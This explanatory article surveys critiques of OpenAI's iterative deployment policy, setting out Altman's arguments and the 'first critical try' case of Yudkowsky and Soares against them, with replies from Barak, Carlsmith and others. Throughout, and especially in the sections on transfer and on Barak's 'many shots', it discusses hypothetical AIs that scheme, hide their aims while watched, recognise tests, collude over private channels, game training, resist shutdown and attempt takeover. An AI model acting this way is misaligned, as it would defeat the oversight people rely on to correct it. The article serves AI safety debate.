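# Critiques of iterative deployment as a strategy for reaching safe superintelligence

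## OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successively more capable AI systems to users and using the lessons of each release to make the next system safer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defended it since 2023 (at first also under the name "continuous deployment") as the best way to bring very powerful AI into the world. The policy is contentious mainly because it is supposed to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Ten years* (2025) that the company would almost certainly build superintelligence within another decade.

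Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote several of the texts that defend iterative deployment. Its best-known critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent years on alignment theory and now campaigns against building superintelligence.

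### What the phrase covers

People use "iterative deployment" for several practices that can occur separately. It ordinarily means gradual release to the public, in which a developer gives more users access to each model, or releases stronger models, as it gains confidence. It can also mean increasing capability gradually, so that no model is drastically stronger than the one before, or repeatedly testing and repairing models inside a lab. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes putting a model to limited internal use, seeing failures that the company's tests had missed, pausing access, building new tests from those failures and then restoring access. It credits iterative deployment, although the whole cycle took place among OpenAI's own staff.

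A lab can do any one of these without the others. It might release models to the public in small steps while training far stronger ones in private, in which case progress would look gradual to the public but not to the lab. To close that gap, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed a law barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. The proposal makes sense only if public release and internal progress can diverge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

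### The 2023 argument

OpenAI published its fullest early statement of the policy, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023. Altman, who wrote it, made several arguments without separating them, although they need different kinds of evidence.

The plainest argument is about society. Altman preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to align a superintelligence, but it does depend on steps small enough for society to absorb and on governments using the time, which no developer can guarantee.

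Altman also wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. In a footnote, he cited OpenAI's own record. The company had not expected scale to matter as much as it did, and it had abandoned its early belief in releasing everything. He concluded that planning in a vacuum was very difficult and that developers needed a tight loop between release and revision. He hoped to use this process to answer what AI systems should be allowed to do, how to combat bias and how to deal with job displacement. He gave no example of public use exposing a dangerous goal inside a model.

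The dispute centers on Altman's claim that OpenAI needed to release weaker systems first and learn from them, so as to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". A developer that moves from weak AI to overwhelmingly strong AI in a single jump has one chance to get the design right, and a mistake could be fatal. If it covers the same distance in twenty steps, it can find many of its mistakes while they still do little harm. But Altman claims only to minimize such scenarios, and the twenty steps may still include one that can't be reversed, a problem Soares raised when he commented on a draft.

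Altman then called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, and reported that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. His early example of increasingly aligned models was the shift from the first version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The next stages of the plan also relied on capable models, which would help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models and later help invent better alignment techniques. This argument supports building capable models, but releasing them needs further justification, since researchers can study a model that no customer has ever used. Altman added the condition that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, but he offered no way to measure it.

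The plan works best if takeoff is slow, and Altman thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. In another footnote he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon and a slow takeoff. On this view, an early start leaves less unused computing power available for a sudden jump, and a slow takeoff leaves time to solve the safety problem by experiment. But he also expected that AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If that is right, the time available to learn from each system shrinks just as the systems become most dangerous. To address this, Altman proposed that developers coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, along with independent audits before release and public standards for when to stop a training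 run.

He also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of such harms were empowering malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. He did not list misalignment, though he warned later in the same post that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm. He set no threshold for the shift and named nobody outside the company who would judge when it had happened. The caveat also covers only deployment, so a company could invoke it, stop releasing models and keep training stronger ones.

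### Continuous progress and the GPT-2 precedent

Two years later, OpenAI gave the policy a more general justification in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around the start of March 2025. It contrasted two pictures of how AGI arrives. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems solve toy problems until they suddenly become able to change the world. Developers can prepare for that moment only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, under which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

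The argument's weak point is its assumption that smooth progress yields useful lessons. Even if a model's abilities improve steadily, a safety method that relies on those abilities being limited can work up to a certain level and then fail. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for current models but expected "phase changes" after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. OpenAI had partly conceded the point. It warned against assuming "alignment by default", described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and wrote that nobody had yet proven that increased intelligence can help to align superintelligence. It also foresaw risks too great for ordinary release, in which case it might limit a model to restricted environments or trusted users, or release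 tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that OpenAI's releases were incremental enough. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he told the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2025) that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before.

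Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, objected to the company's account of its own history. OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, over fears of malicious use, and it later presented this as the outsized caution of people who expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the decision, replied that the release of GPT-2 "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He wrote that none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

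The documents from 2019 mostly support him. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Brundage co-wrote, cited the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale as the reason for withholding the full model. It contains no argument about a sudden arrival of AGI. In February OpenAI released only a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training; the full model had 1.5 billion. A version with 355 million followed in May, when the company announced a policy of "staged release" to give people time to assess each model and its effects. OpenAI released a version with 774 million in August and planned to publish the largest a few months later, but warned that it might change the plan in response to findings from its research partners or malicious use of the August model.

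Those findings influenced the decision. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, which it did in November. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the pauses between releases as time to analyze risks and benefits.

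Some evidence also supports OpenAI's version. The February announcement called the decision an experiment and promised further discussion in six months, and the staged plan came only in May. Altman's later account, in *Our principles* (2026), is closer to Brundage's. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but wrote that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

GPT-2 is still a limited precedent. OpenAI had already trained the full model when it released the smallest one, so the staged release only widened access to existing capabilities. OpenAI was studying what people would do with generated text, and a wrong answer would have been survivable. The episode shows that a lab can hold a model back, collect evidence and then decide whether to release it, but it offers little guidance on a model that might itself resist correction.

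Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was using it to set up a "burden of proof" under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them. He called that mentality very dangerous for advanced AI. Mowshowitz objected to the use of hindsight. He argued that although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, the point of releasing it in stages was to test whether it was harmless while OpenAI could still withdraw it. He thought iterative deployment was a good policy only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop.

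### Today's AI and superintelligence

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was applying different rules to present systems and to superintelligence. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought. One regards AI as a normal technology, to which society adapts much as it did to the printing press or the internet. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen, and ordinary regulation may not be able to do much about it. OpenAI wanted AI at roughly the level of the time to "diffuse everywhere", with little regulation beyond what already existed. The company considered it obvious that a developer must have reliable ways to align and control a superintelligence before releasing it, and wrote that this would take more technical work. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it nears systems capable of recursive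 self-improvement, or AI that builds its own more capable successors.

That condition requires a developer to have the means of control before it releases anything, whereas under iterative deployment the developer learns from the use of each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognize when the condition starts to apply, which is awkward because the company had described AGI as one point in a continuous series.

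In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman argued that no lab can ensure a good future alone, so society needs its own defenses against what models make possible. His examples were countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case a model makes it easier to create a new one, and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He called this an expansion of iterative deployment, because society needs time to contend with each level of capability and adjust to it. He did not mean it as OpenAI's "only safety strategy", since the company also had to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. By November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence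 becomes relative to people.

Altman's argument about time to adapt and regulate concerns society's adjustment, as does the 2026 turn toward biological and software defenses. His claims that weaker releases reduce one-shot situations and that safety work needs the most capable models mostly concern alignment. Learning from real use serves both purposes, because it reveals scams and biased answers as well as behavior the developers never intended. Soares, Yudkowsky and their allies mainly attack the alignment claims. They can accept that using ChatGPT has helped the public understand AI and still deny that releasing systems people can switch off teaches anyone how to align a system that can't be switched off.

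## The argument that deploying weak systems leaves one decisive attempt

Altman showed Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* before OpenAI published it. In the draft, Altman wrote that deploying weaker systems would "avoid" a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Soares commented that he did not think this would help avoid the one-shot problems he expected, and that it struck him as a rationalization for pushing capabilities forward. In the published post, "avoid" became "minimize" and "scenario" became "scenarios", but Altman did not say which scenarios would remain.

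Soares also doubted that continuous deployment would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. He noted that some people predict a sudden jump, such as an AI rapidly improving itself, that has almost nothing to do with how a lab releases its models. The plan he had heard for a slower takeoff was to deploy continuously and hope to learn something, and he expected little from it. Altman did not change his sentences about a gradual transition and a slow takeoff. Soares had said he was recording his disagreement about the gradual transition without arguing for it, so Altman had little to answer.

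Altman made larger changes elsewhere. The draft listed learning from deployments as a benefit of a gradual transition. Soares pointed out that developers can also learn by studying the inner workings of the systems they already have, and the published sentence no longer mentions learning. Soares also warned that capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and Altman added a sentence on the ratio between the two. Altman cut a statement about OpenAI's approach to alignment research after Soares said the approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very aligned.

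Soares was still disappointed. He thought Altman had deleted and rephrased text "so as to admit more models (sometimes including mine)" but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change Altman's mind on the important disagreements. Soares guessed that he had been too polite, and he published the comments with blunter versions added. In the blunter comment on one-shot scenarios, he wrote that they require "a bunch more" than continuously deploying weak systems, and that no leading lab seemed on track to acquire what was missing. This is easier to defend than his original comment because it treats deployment as insufficient but leaves open that it might help.

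### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares have given their reasons at length elsewhere. Put in order, the argument is:

1. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI could defeat humanity.
2. If alignment fails at that level, nobody can correct the failure afterwards.
3. The methods that developers rely on at that level must therefore come from trials on systems below it.
4. Systems below that level differ from systems above it in ways that matter for alignment.
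5. Present understanding of AI is too weak to bridge the difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a developer that goes ahead will almost certainly fail on the decisive attempt, however much it has learned from earlier models. The first three premises establish only that there is such an attempt. The chance of failure depends on the last two, which concern transfer, or how well lessons and methods that work on weaker systems still work on stronger ones.

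### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky called the decisive attempt the "first critical try". He meant the first time anyone operates an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a misaligned system would kill everyone and leave no one to try again. He defined this level by what an AI could do. One example is an AI that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. Another is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them.

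Yudkowsky offered the molecular machines as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could manage. Many readers find them far-fetched, but the first premise requires only that some route exists. Altman's warning about misaligned superintelligence suggests that OpenAI accepts something close to this premise. It is harder to say where the threshold lies. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that people won't necessarily know when they are making the first critical try. A lab could pass the threshold with a model that it regards as one more step in a series.

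Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a lab would not remove the danger by staying below the threshold, because a weak, safe system does nothing to prevent someone else from building a strong one. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He concluded that humanity had to solve the problem within a time limit and on the first critical try, and he thought either constraint alone would be a grave threat by historical standards.

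The third premise follows from how developers train models. They observe what a model does and adjust it to discourage behavior they don't want. They can't correct behavior that kills them, so they have to train the system while it is too weak to be a threat, and the effects of that training have to last once the system is strong. Yudkowsky allowed that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. He wrote that if humanity could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed everything, it would work out within a century which ideas were sound.

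### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call the period when AI could not defeat humanity "Before" and the period when it could "After". In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that developers must align an AI Before and that the alignment must then carry over to After, where nobody has been able to test it. They apply this to groups of AIs as well as single ones. They also count an AI's ability to resist alignment as a separate danger, which might arise before the AI could kill anyone.

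To illustrate the problem, they imagine that you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can beat him up or deny him the real job, whereas an actual dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. Both a decent Bob and a patient, power-hungry Bob would behave well during the trial, so you would learn little from his good behavior about which one you have.

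The example convincingly shows the limits of behavioral tests when the subject has a reason to pass them, but it isn't evidence that an AI would have hidden ambitions. It also leaves out much of what developers can do with an AI that nobody could do with Bob, such as running the same test on thousands of copies, inspecting the system's internal workings or staging a convincing opportunity to seize power. AI systems will also probably take on real responsibilities in stages, which would give an AI that was hiding its ambitions more chances to reveal them by mistake.

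Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the idea of a staged opportunity by saying that an AI which falls for a fake weapon is not the AI that matters. A more capable system would know the difference between being told that it has a weapon and having built one. To read the AI's mind, researchers would need a theory of how its thinking changes when it gains real power or builds smarter successors, and they would have developed that theory Before too. This is a good defense of the third premise, since every tool for getting around the problem has to be developed Before, but it doesn't show that the tools would fail.

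### Three analogies from engineering and war

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on May 4, 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He had come to think that people in AI safety kept misunderstanding the phrase "one shot", and he suggested "irretrievability" instead. Most of the essay consists of three historical cases.

NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, because no technician could reach it on Mars. In November 1982, after the lander had operated for six years, they sent an update to stop its battery from running too low. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive signals. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

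The Viking case supports the second premise, because the error destroyed the means of correcting errors. Iterative deployment also depends on such means, since a lab that discovers a dangerous flaw must still be able to withdraw the model, retrain it or switch it off. A hostile superintelligence could deliberately prevent all three, whereas Viking's loss was an accident. But Viking had only one channel for repairs, and a lab can maintain several that don't fail together. Yudkowsky answers that safeguards hold off the danger without removing it, as an airplane's wings hold it up without abolishing gravity. That is true, but airplanes also show that people can manage a permanent danger very well.

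NASA's engineers could not test the Mars Observer probe in the conditions it would meet. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. A valve probably leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which accumulated in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky grants that their knowledge took the mission most of the way, but he argues that it wasn't enough and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood the probe's valves.

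Mars Observer illustrates well how a test can miss something important, but Yudkowsky chose it because it failed. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a case where people got something complex right the first time, after practicing in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough. A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* gave something closer to a failure rate. Until about 2009, around half of all cubesats, which are small satellites often built by universities, never made contact or went silent within days. Aligning a superintelligence is surely harder than building a cubesat, but we can't use spaceflight to measure how much harder.

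France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they thought would take an invading army at least three days to cross, and more probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell. French soldiers had fought many engagements in which a mistake was survivable, but the country had only one chance to prepare for the war. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France could not rebuild its defenses between battalions.

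This is the most useful of the three analogies for iterative deployment, because it involves an opponent and because France really had learned from earlier experience. It is also the easiest to dispute. One commenter pointed out that Germany's plan was also a one-shot gamble, and it worked. In a war between equals, having a single attempt pushes each side's chances toward even, so the analogy holds only if humanity is much the weaker side. Another commenter, relying on military historians, wrote that France had intended the Maginot Line to push the fighting into Belgium, where its field army would meet the Germans. By that account, the fortifications worked as intended and the failure was the field army's. Yudkowsky replied that French war games had exposed the weakness in the Ardennes, that the high command had dismissed it, and that this was enough to lose the war.

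### Survivable errors

A common objection is that many mistakes with a very capable AI would not be fatal. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition. A company can design a bad shoe and then a better one, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, the second premise holds if a superintelligence could make one sufficiently severe error, however many harmless ones it also makes.

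This answers the objection, but it makes the premise less alarming than it sounds. Carlsmith notes that even a sip of bottled water is a critical try in this sense, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but people drink it because that is very unlikely. A reader of *Irretrievability* likewise complained that if "one-shot" just means irreversible, the word adds nothing, because every extinction is irreversible. Another reader offered a better definition, under which a try is critical if it is likely to prevent further attempts. A failed mission to deflect an asteroid may leave time for a second mission, but a misaligned superintelligence could stop people from launching another superintelligence.

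Even on that definition, a lot depends on how alignment fails. A system might game the measure its trainers use to score it, or misunderstand a goal in a new situation, without ever trying to escape human control. One commenter argued that such failures need not be existential, so the danger depends on how likely a failure of alignment is to produce a schemer, meaning an AI that conceals its aims while seeking power. The second premise is plausible for schemers but much weaker for other failures. One thesis in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is that "humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", which would weaken the premise further if true.

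An AI attempting a takeover may also get only one attempt, since people who catch it could shut it down. This gives humanity some protection against systems that are only slightly too weak to succeed. But an AI can try again if its failed attempt goes unnoticed, and a single success leaves humanity no second chance.

### Several superintelligences

One objection is that no single AI may ever be strong enough to win, because others would hold it in check. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that using AIs to check one another would also have to work the first time, since any rehearsal with weaker systems would again differ from the case that matters. Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences could negotiate with one another. If none of them cared about people, they could gain more by dividing up the Earth's resources than by sparing humanity out of respect for the existing legal order. That reply assumes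 that developers have failed to align any of them. He draws that conclusion from the last two premises, so he can't use it to support the first.

Carlsmith uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean, roughly, an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He thinks it is not obvious that any single AI will ever have one, and he wants people to work to prevent it by keeping power distributed and improving defensive technology. But the defenders may need superhuman AI themselves, for example to stop a superhuman hacker or to supervise an assistant whose behavior no human can follow. People would then be relying on a collection of AIs that could defeat humanity if they all cooperated.

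Carlsmith suggests ways to reduce this risk, such as denying AIs private channels for coordinating, or using defensive tools that are not agents. He doubts that blocking coordination would work for long against highly superintelligent systems. Even without coordinating, many AIs could seek power within a short period, perhaps because a war has made everyone vulnerable or one AI's attempt has encouraged the rest. If the attempts come months apart, people have more time to contain each one.

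So the first premise is stronger when it covers groups of AIs as well as individuals. But a takeover by a group requires many systems to go wrong at about the same time, which is less likely than a single failure unless the failures share a cause. If labs train their systems in similar ways, that might well be such a cause.

### The charge of relying on pure theory

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that humanity must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach anyone anything about alignment. A related suspicion is that MIRI, which used to publish mathematical papers, wants a proof of safety before anyone builds anything.

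Yudkowsky denies holding either view. He writes in *Irretrievability* that mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. *AGI Ruin* supports his account of the standard he was setting. He said there that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also said that an aligned superintelligence might take six months to build if someone had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and complained that nobody has one. The real disagreement is over how much people can learn from weaker systems. Still, *AGI Ruin* is so pessimistic about this that Christiano's reading was only a mild exaggeration, as one commenter judged after rereading it.

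Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate answer to people who call their position unscientific. They imagine aliens who offer the Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have many successful predictions to support the theory, but they would still fail because it breaks down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The story shows that a large body of evidence can all come from the wrong range of conditions, but not that the evidence from today's AI does.

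### What does not follow from the first three premises

Someone can accept that there will be a decisive attempt and still expect it to succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, made this clear in a comment on *Irretrievability*. He treats both words in "first critical" as matters of degree. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs from what came before. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first try. If the only problems were a single first critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects, he would put the chance of success at about two-thirds. He is far more pessimistic overall, mainly because he expects several such tries, by companies racing each other with systems they don't understand.

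The chance of getting through every attempt depends heavily on how many there are. If each has an independent one-third chance of failure, the chance of getting through two is (2/3)², or about 44 percent. The one-third is a guess, and the attempts would probably not be independent, since a method that worked once is more likely to work again. But the first three premises don't limit humanity to one decisive attempt. Each new generation of AI could bring another, until some generation can align its successors reliably.

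Kokotajlo also describes ways to make a try less critical, such as layers of monitoring and redundancy, or incentives for AIs to cooperate. Very realistic tests would make the try less of a first one. Labs can pursue all of these while continuing to deploy models, so the three premises don't by themselves require anyone to stop. The premises also don't guarantee that stopping is safer. One commenter objected that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be a one-shot problem too, because a failed ban might give the lead to a worse developer.

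The premises also apply to a lab that keeps every model private, since it would face the same threshold with methods developed on weaker systems. So would researchers who followed Soares's advice and concentrated on understanding how existing models work inside. Altman's published claim that deploying weaker systems can "minimize" one-shot scenarios is compatible with all three premises, as long as what OpenAI learns from those systems still holds for the ones that could defeat it.

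## How much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from weaker systems to transfer badly, mainly because a weak AI and a strong one have different options. An AI that researchers can test safely has no realistic way to take over, and if it reasons well it knows this. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares such a test to lending people ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Because only the larger sum is worth stealing, someone who repays the ten dollars might still keep the billion.

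A weak system also has a reason to behave while people are watching. Yudkowsky imagines the philosophers of a Greek city-state choosing a future dictator by observing a boy. The boy knows they are watching and that bigger people will hit him if he misbehaves. His brain will also have changed by the time he takes power, and an AI could change far more on its way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to their book that an AI might also build successors whose inner workings differ from anything researchers have studied.

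Kokotajlo gave more mundane reasons in a comment on the essay. Labs tend to combine many small improvements in each new model, so it differs from the last in several ways at once. It is fairly easy to test a rocket realistically, because it flies the same with a dummy as with an astronaut of the same weight, but a capable AI may notice that it is being tested. A sincerely obedient AI could also change its mind once it is constantly exchanging arguments with a huge number of copies of itself. Developers also fix the failures they can see, and Kokotajlo had warned in 2025 that this might make models seem better aligned with each generation while they get worse in ways that no test measures.

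Some of these reasons apply to fewer cases than others. The chance to take over matters only if an AI wants to take over, and the examples of the borrower, the boy and the would-be dictator Bob are not evidence that an AI would have bad intentions. An AI that changes its mind, or a flaw that no test measures, would be a problem even if the system had never hidden anything.

Engineers do sometimes cross a gap like this on the first attempt, if they understand a system well enough to predict how it will behave in new conditions. The fifth premise is that nobody understands AI that well. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but couldn't predict which new ones would. His politer comparison is to early metallurgists, who made alloys by trial and error without understanding their crystal structure. They did produce reliable metal, but they could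 also recover when some of it broke.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks developers have more control than this suggests. In his September 2025 post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he pointed out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, which is why people keep finding security holes in it, but Microsoft can still shape it and people can still use it. In the discussion that followed, he added that when today's models lie or cheat, researchers can often trace the behavior to something in training, such as a reward for pleasing users or passing coding tests. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier than predicting one, and developers will need to predict failures before the decisive attempt. Still, a predictive theory usually starts with explanations that keep holding up from one model to the next.

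### Barak's case for many shots

Barak mainly objected to dividing history into Before and After. He expects a long sequence of models from several companies, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Developers would then only have to generalize from the first *n* problems to problem *n* + 1, never directly from a user who gets a drug recipe by tricking a chatbot to an AI that takes over the world.

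Barak extended Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Bob, the mock dictator, to many generations of Bobs. They start as interns, become junior and then senior staff, and perhaps go on to run a real town and then a province. For the critics to be right, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly at every stage, even though none is perfect at anything else. Barak thought it much more likely that dangerous tendencies would show up in increasingly large failures, well before one could kill everyone. He expected humanity to have many shots at AI safety, but thought it "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

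Barak believes that current alignment methods won't scale and that researchers need new ones. He also accepts that once society relies deeply on AI, the systems could cause an extinction-level disaster if they all turned malicious at once.

Yudkowsky replied that continuous motion between Before and After "does not change the need to generalize across them". Another commenter noted that Barak seemed to grant that need and to argue only that people would be able to meet it. Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to get useful work out of AI that may be misaligned, made a similar argument, pointing out that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia. Two settings can differ in ways that don't matter, and Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky's argument was too abstract to show that the difference between Before and After does matter.

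Several commenters doubted that a misaligned AI would give itself away. If it is clever enough to cause moderate harm, it may also be clever enough to see that people would respond by shutting it down. One commenter gave the example of an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days and then makes an all-out attempt, so its behavior changes suddenly even though its abilities have grown smoothly.

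Barak answered that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. He wrote that with many copies from several companies, people might detect some attempts even if every copy made the calculation correctly. He found it especially implausible that a model would identify with later models and wait for one of them to act. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, asked whether Barak would change his mind if scheming AIs did not care which of them won, because they could then be patient. Greenblatt agreed that researchers could probably study scheming in advance, but thought the work could easily go badly. If AIs learn to conceal their aims reliably at one level of ability and can take over only at a higher one, researchers will mostly study systems below the first level, which may be unlike more capable ones. Barak granted that scheming and collusion are among the hardest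 things to study, and that the research might show them getting worse with scale.

People also have to act on the failures they see. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming suspected that the more useful a model is, the more misalignment people will tolerate from it. The co-author also expected that, by default, the rate of observed misbehavior would fall to zero and look like progress, because models would get better at recognizing tests and developers would train against the symptoms without fixing the cause.

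Chernobyl is an example of people explaining a danger away. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had calculated how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the fix too expensive for such a risk and forbade operators to approach those conditions, but the control system didn't display the quantity operators needed to judge how close they were. Barak accepts that something similar could happen with AI. His prediction that failures will be visible would then be correct, but iterative deployment would still have failed, because it requires developers to learn from failures as well as see them.

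He also called the binary view "anti-empirical" because its defenders can dismiss any good result from today's AI as belonging to Before. That is a weakness, but some commenters named results that would influence them. One wanted models to almost never fail at things they can already do right, such as not deleting a user's whole codebase, or else a full understanding of the small version of GPT-2. Either would have raised this commenter's confidence without changing their overall view.

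Progress can be continuous and still leave little time to learn. In 2025 Barak described the length of task that AI can complete as roughly quadrupling every year, a pace he expected to leave substantial time between milestones. He also considered a fast case in which AI trains its own successors, with one model taking eight months to train, the next four and the next two. If that continued, every later model would arrive within eight months of the first, and the time available to study each model would be half that for the one before.

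The critic Clara Collier had also argued that slow, continuous progress would give humanity more than one chance. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz replied that what people now call slow progress is still fast enough to leave effectively one chance, though with many clear warnings beforehand.

Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but he expected it to be fast. To be reassured, he would have wanted to see AIs scheme against their developers, take over a data center or win the leadership's trust, and misbehave further before people caught them and shut them down. He thought that if this happened repeatedly before any AI could take over the world, people would have several opportunities to learn how to control AI of about that strength. He expected progress to be too fast for it to happen even once.

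### A worked example

Suppose a lab reaches superintelligence in ten steps, and at each step its alignment methods either carry over or fail disastrously. The numbers here and the independence of the steps are assumptions. If every step has a 99 percent chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. If the tenth step instead has only a 50 percent chance, the overall chance falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46 percent.

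A lab that has completed nine steps can't tell from its success which case it is in, because the chance of nine successes in a row is about 91 percent in both. The lab needs information about the tenth step itself, such as a good reason to think that it resembles the ninth.

Barak would object that developers get much more from each step than a pass or fail result. They also see small failures and can measure tendencies such as deception. If these get worse between the sixth and ninth steps, the lab is warned. But if the tenth step is the first at which an AI could win, the earlier measurements may reveal least about what has changed.

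### Learning something and learning enough

After Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* in May 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used the comments to collect older remarks that he thought misrepresented the idea of a first critical try. In these remarks, Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error, and Carlsmith noted that people still get to learn from failures that don't kill everyone. The alignment researcher Sam Marks had written that the "first critical try" framing downplays trial and error. He thought AI systems might start deceiving people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate.

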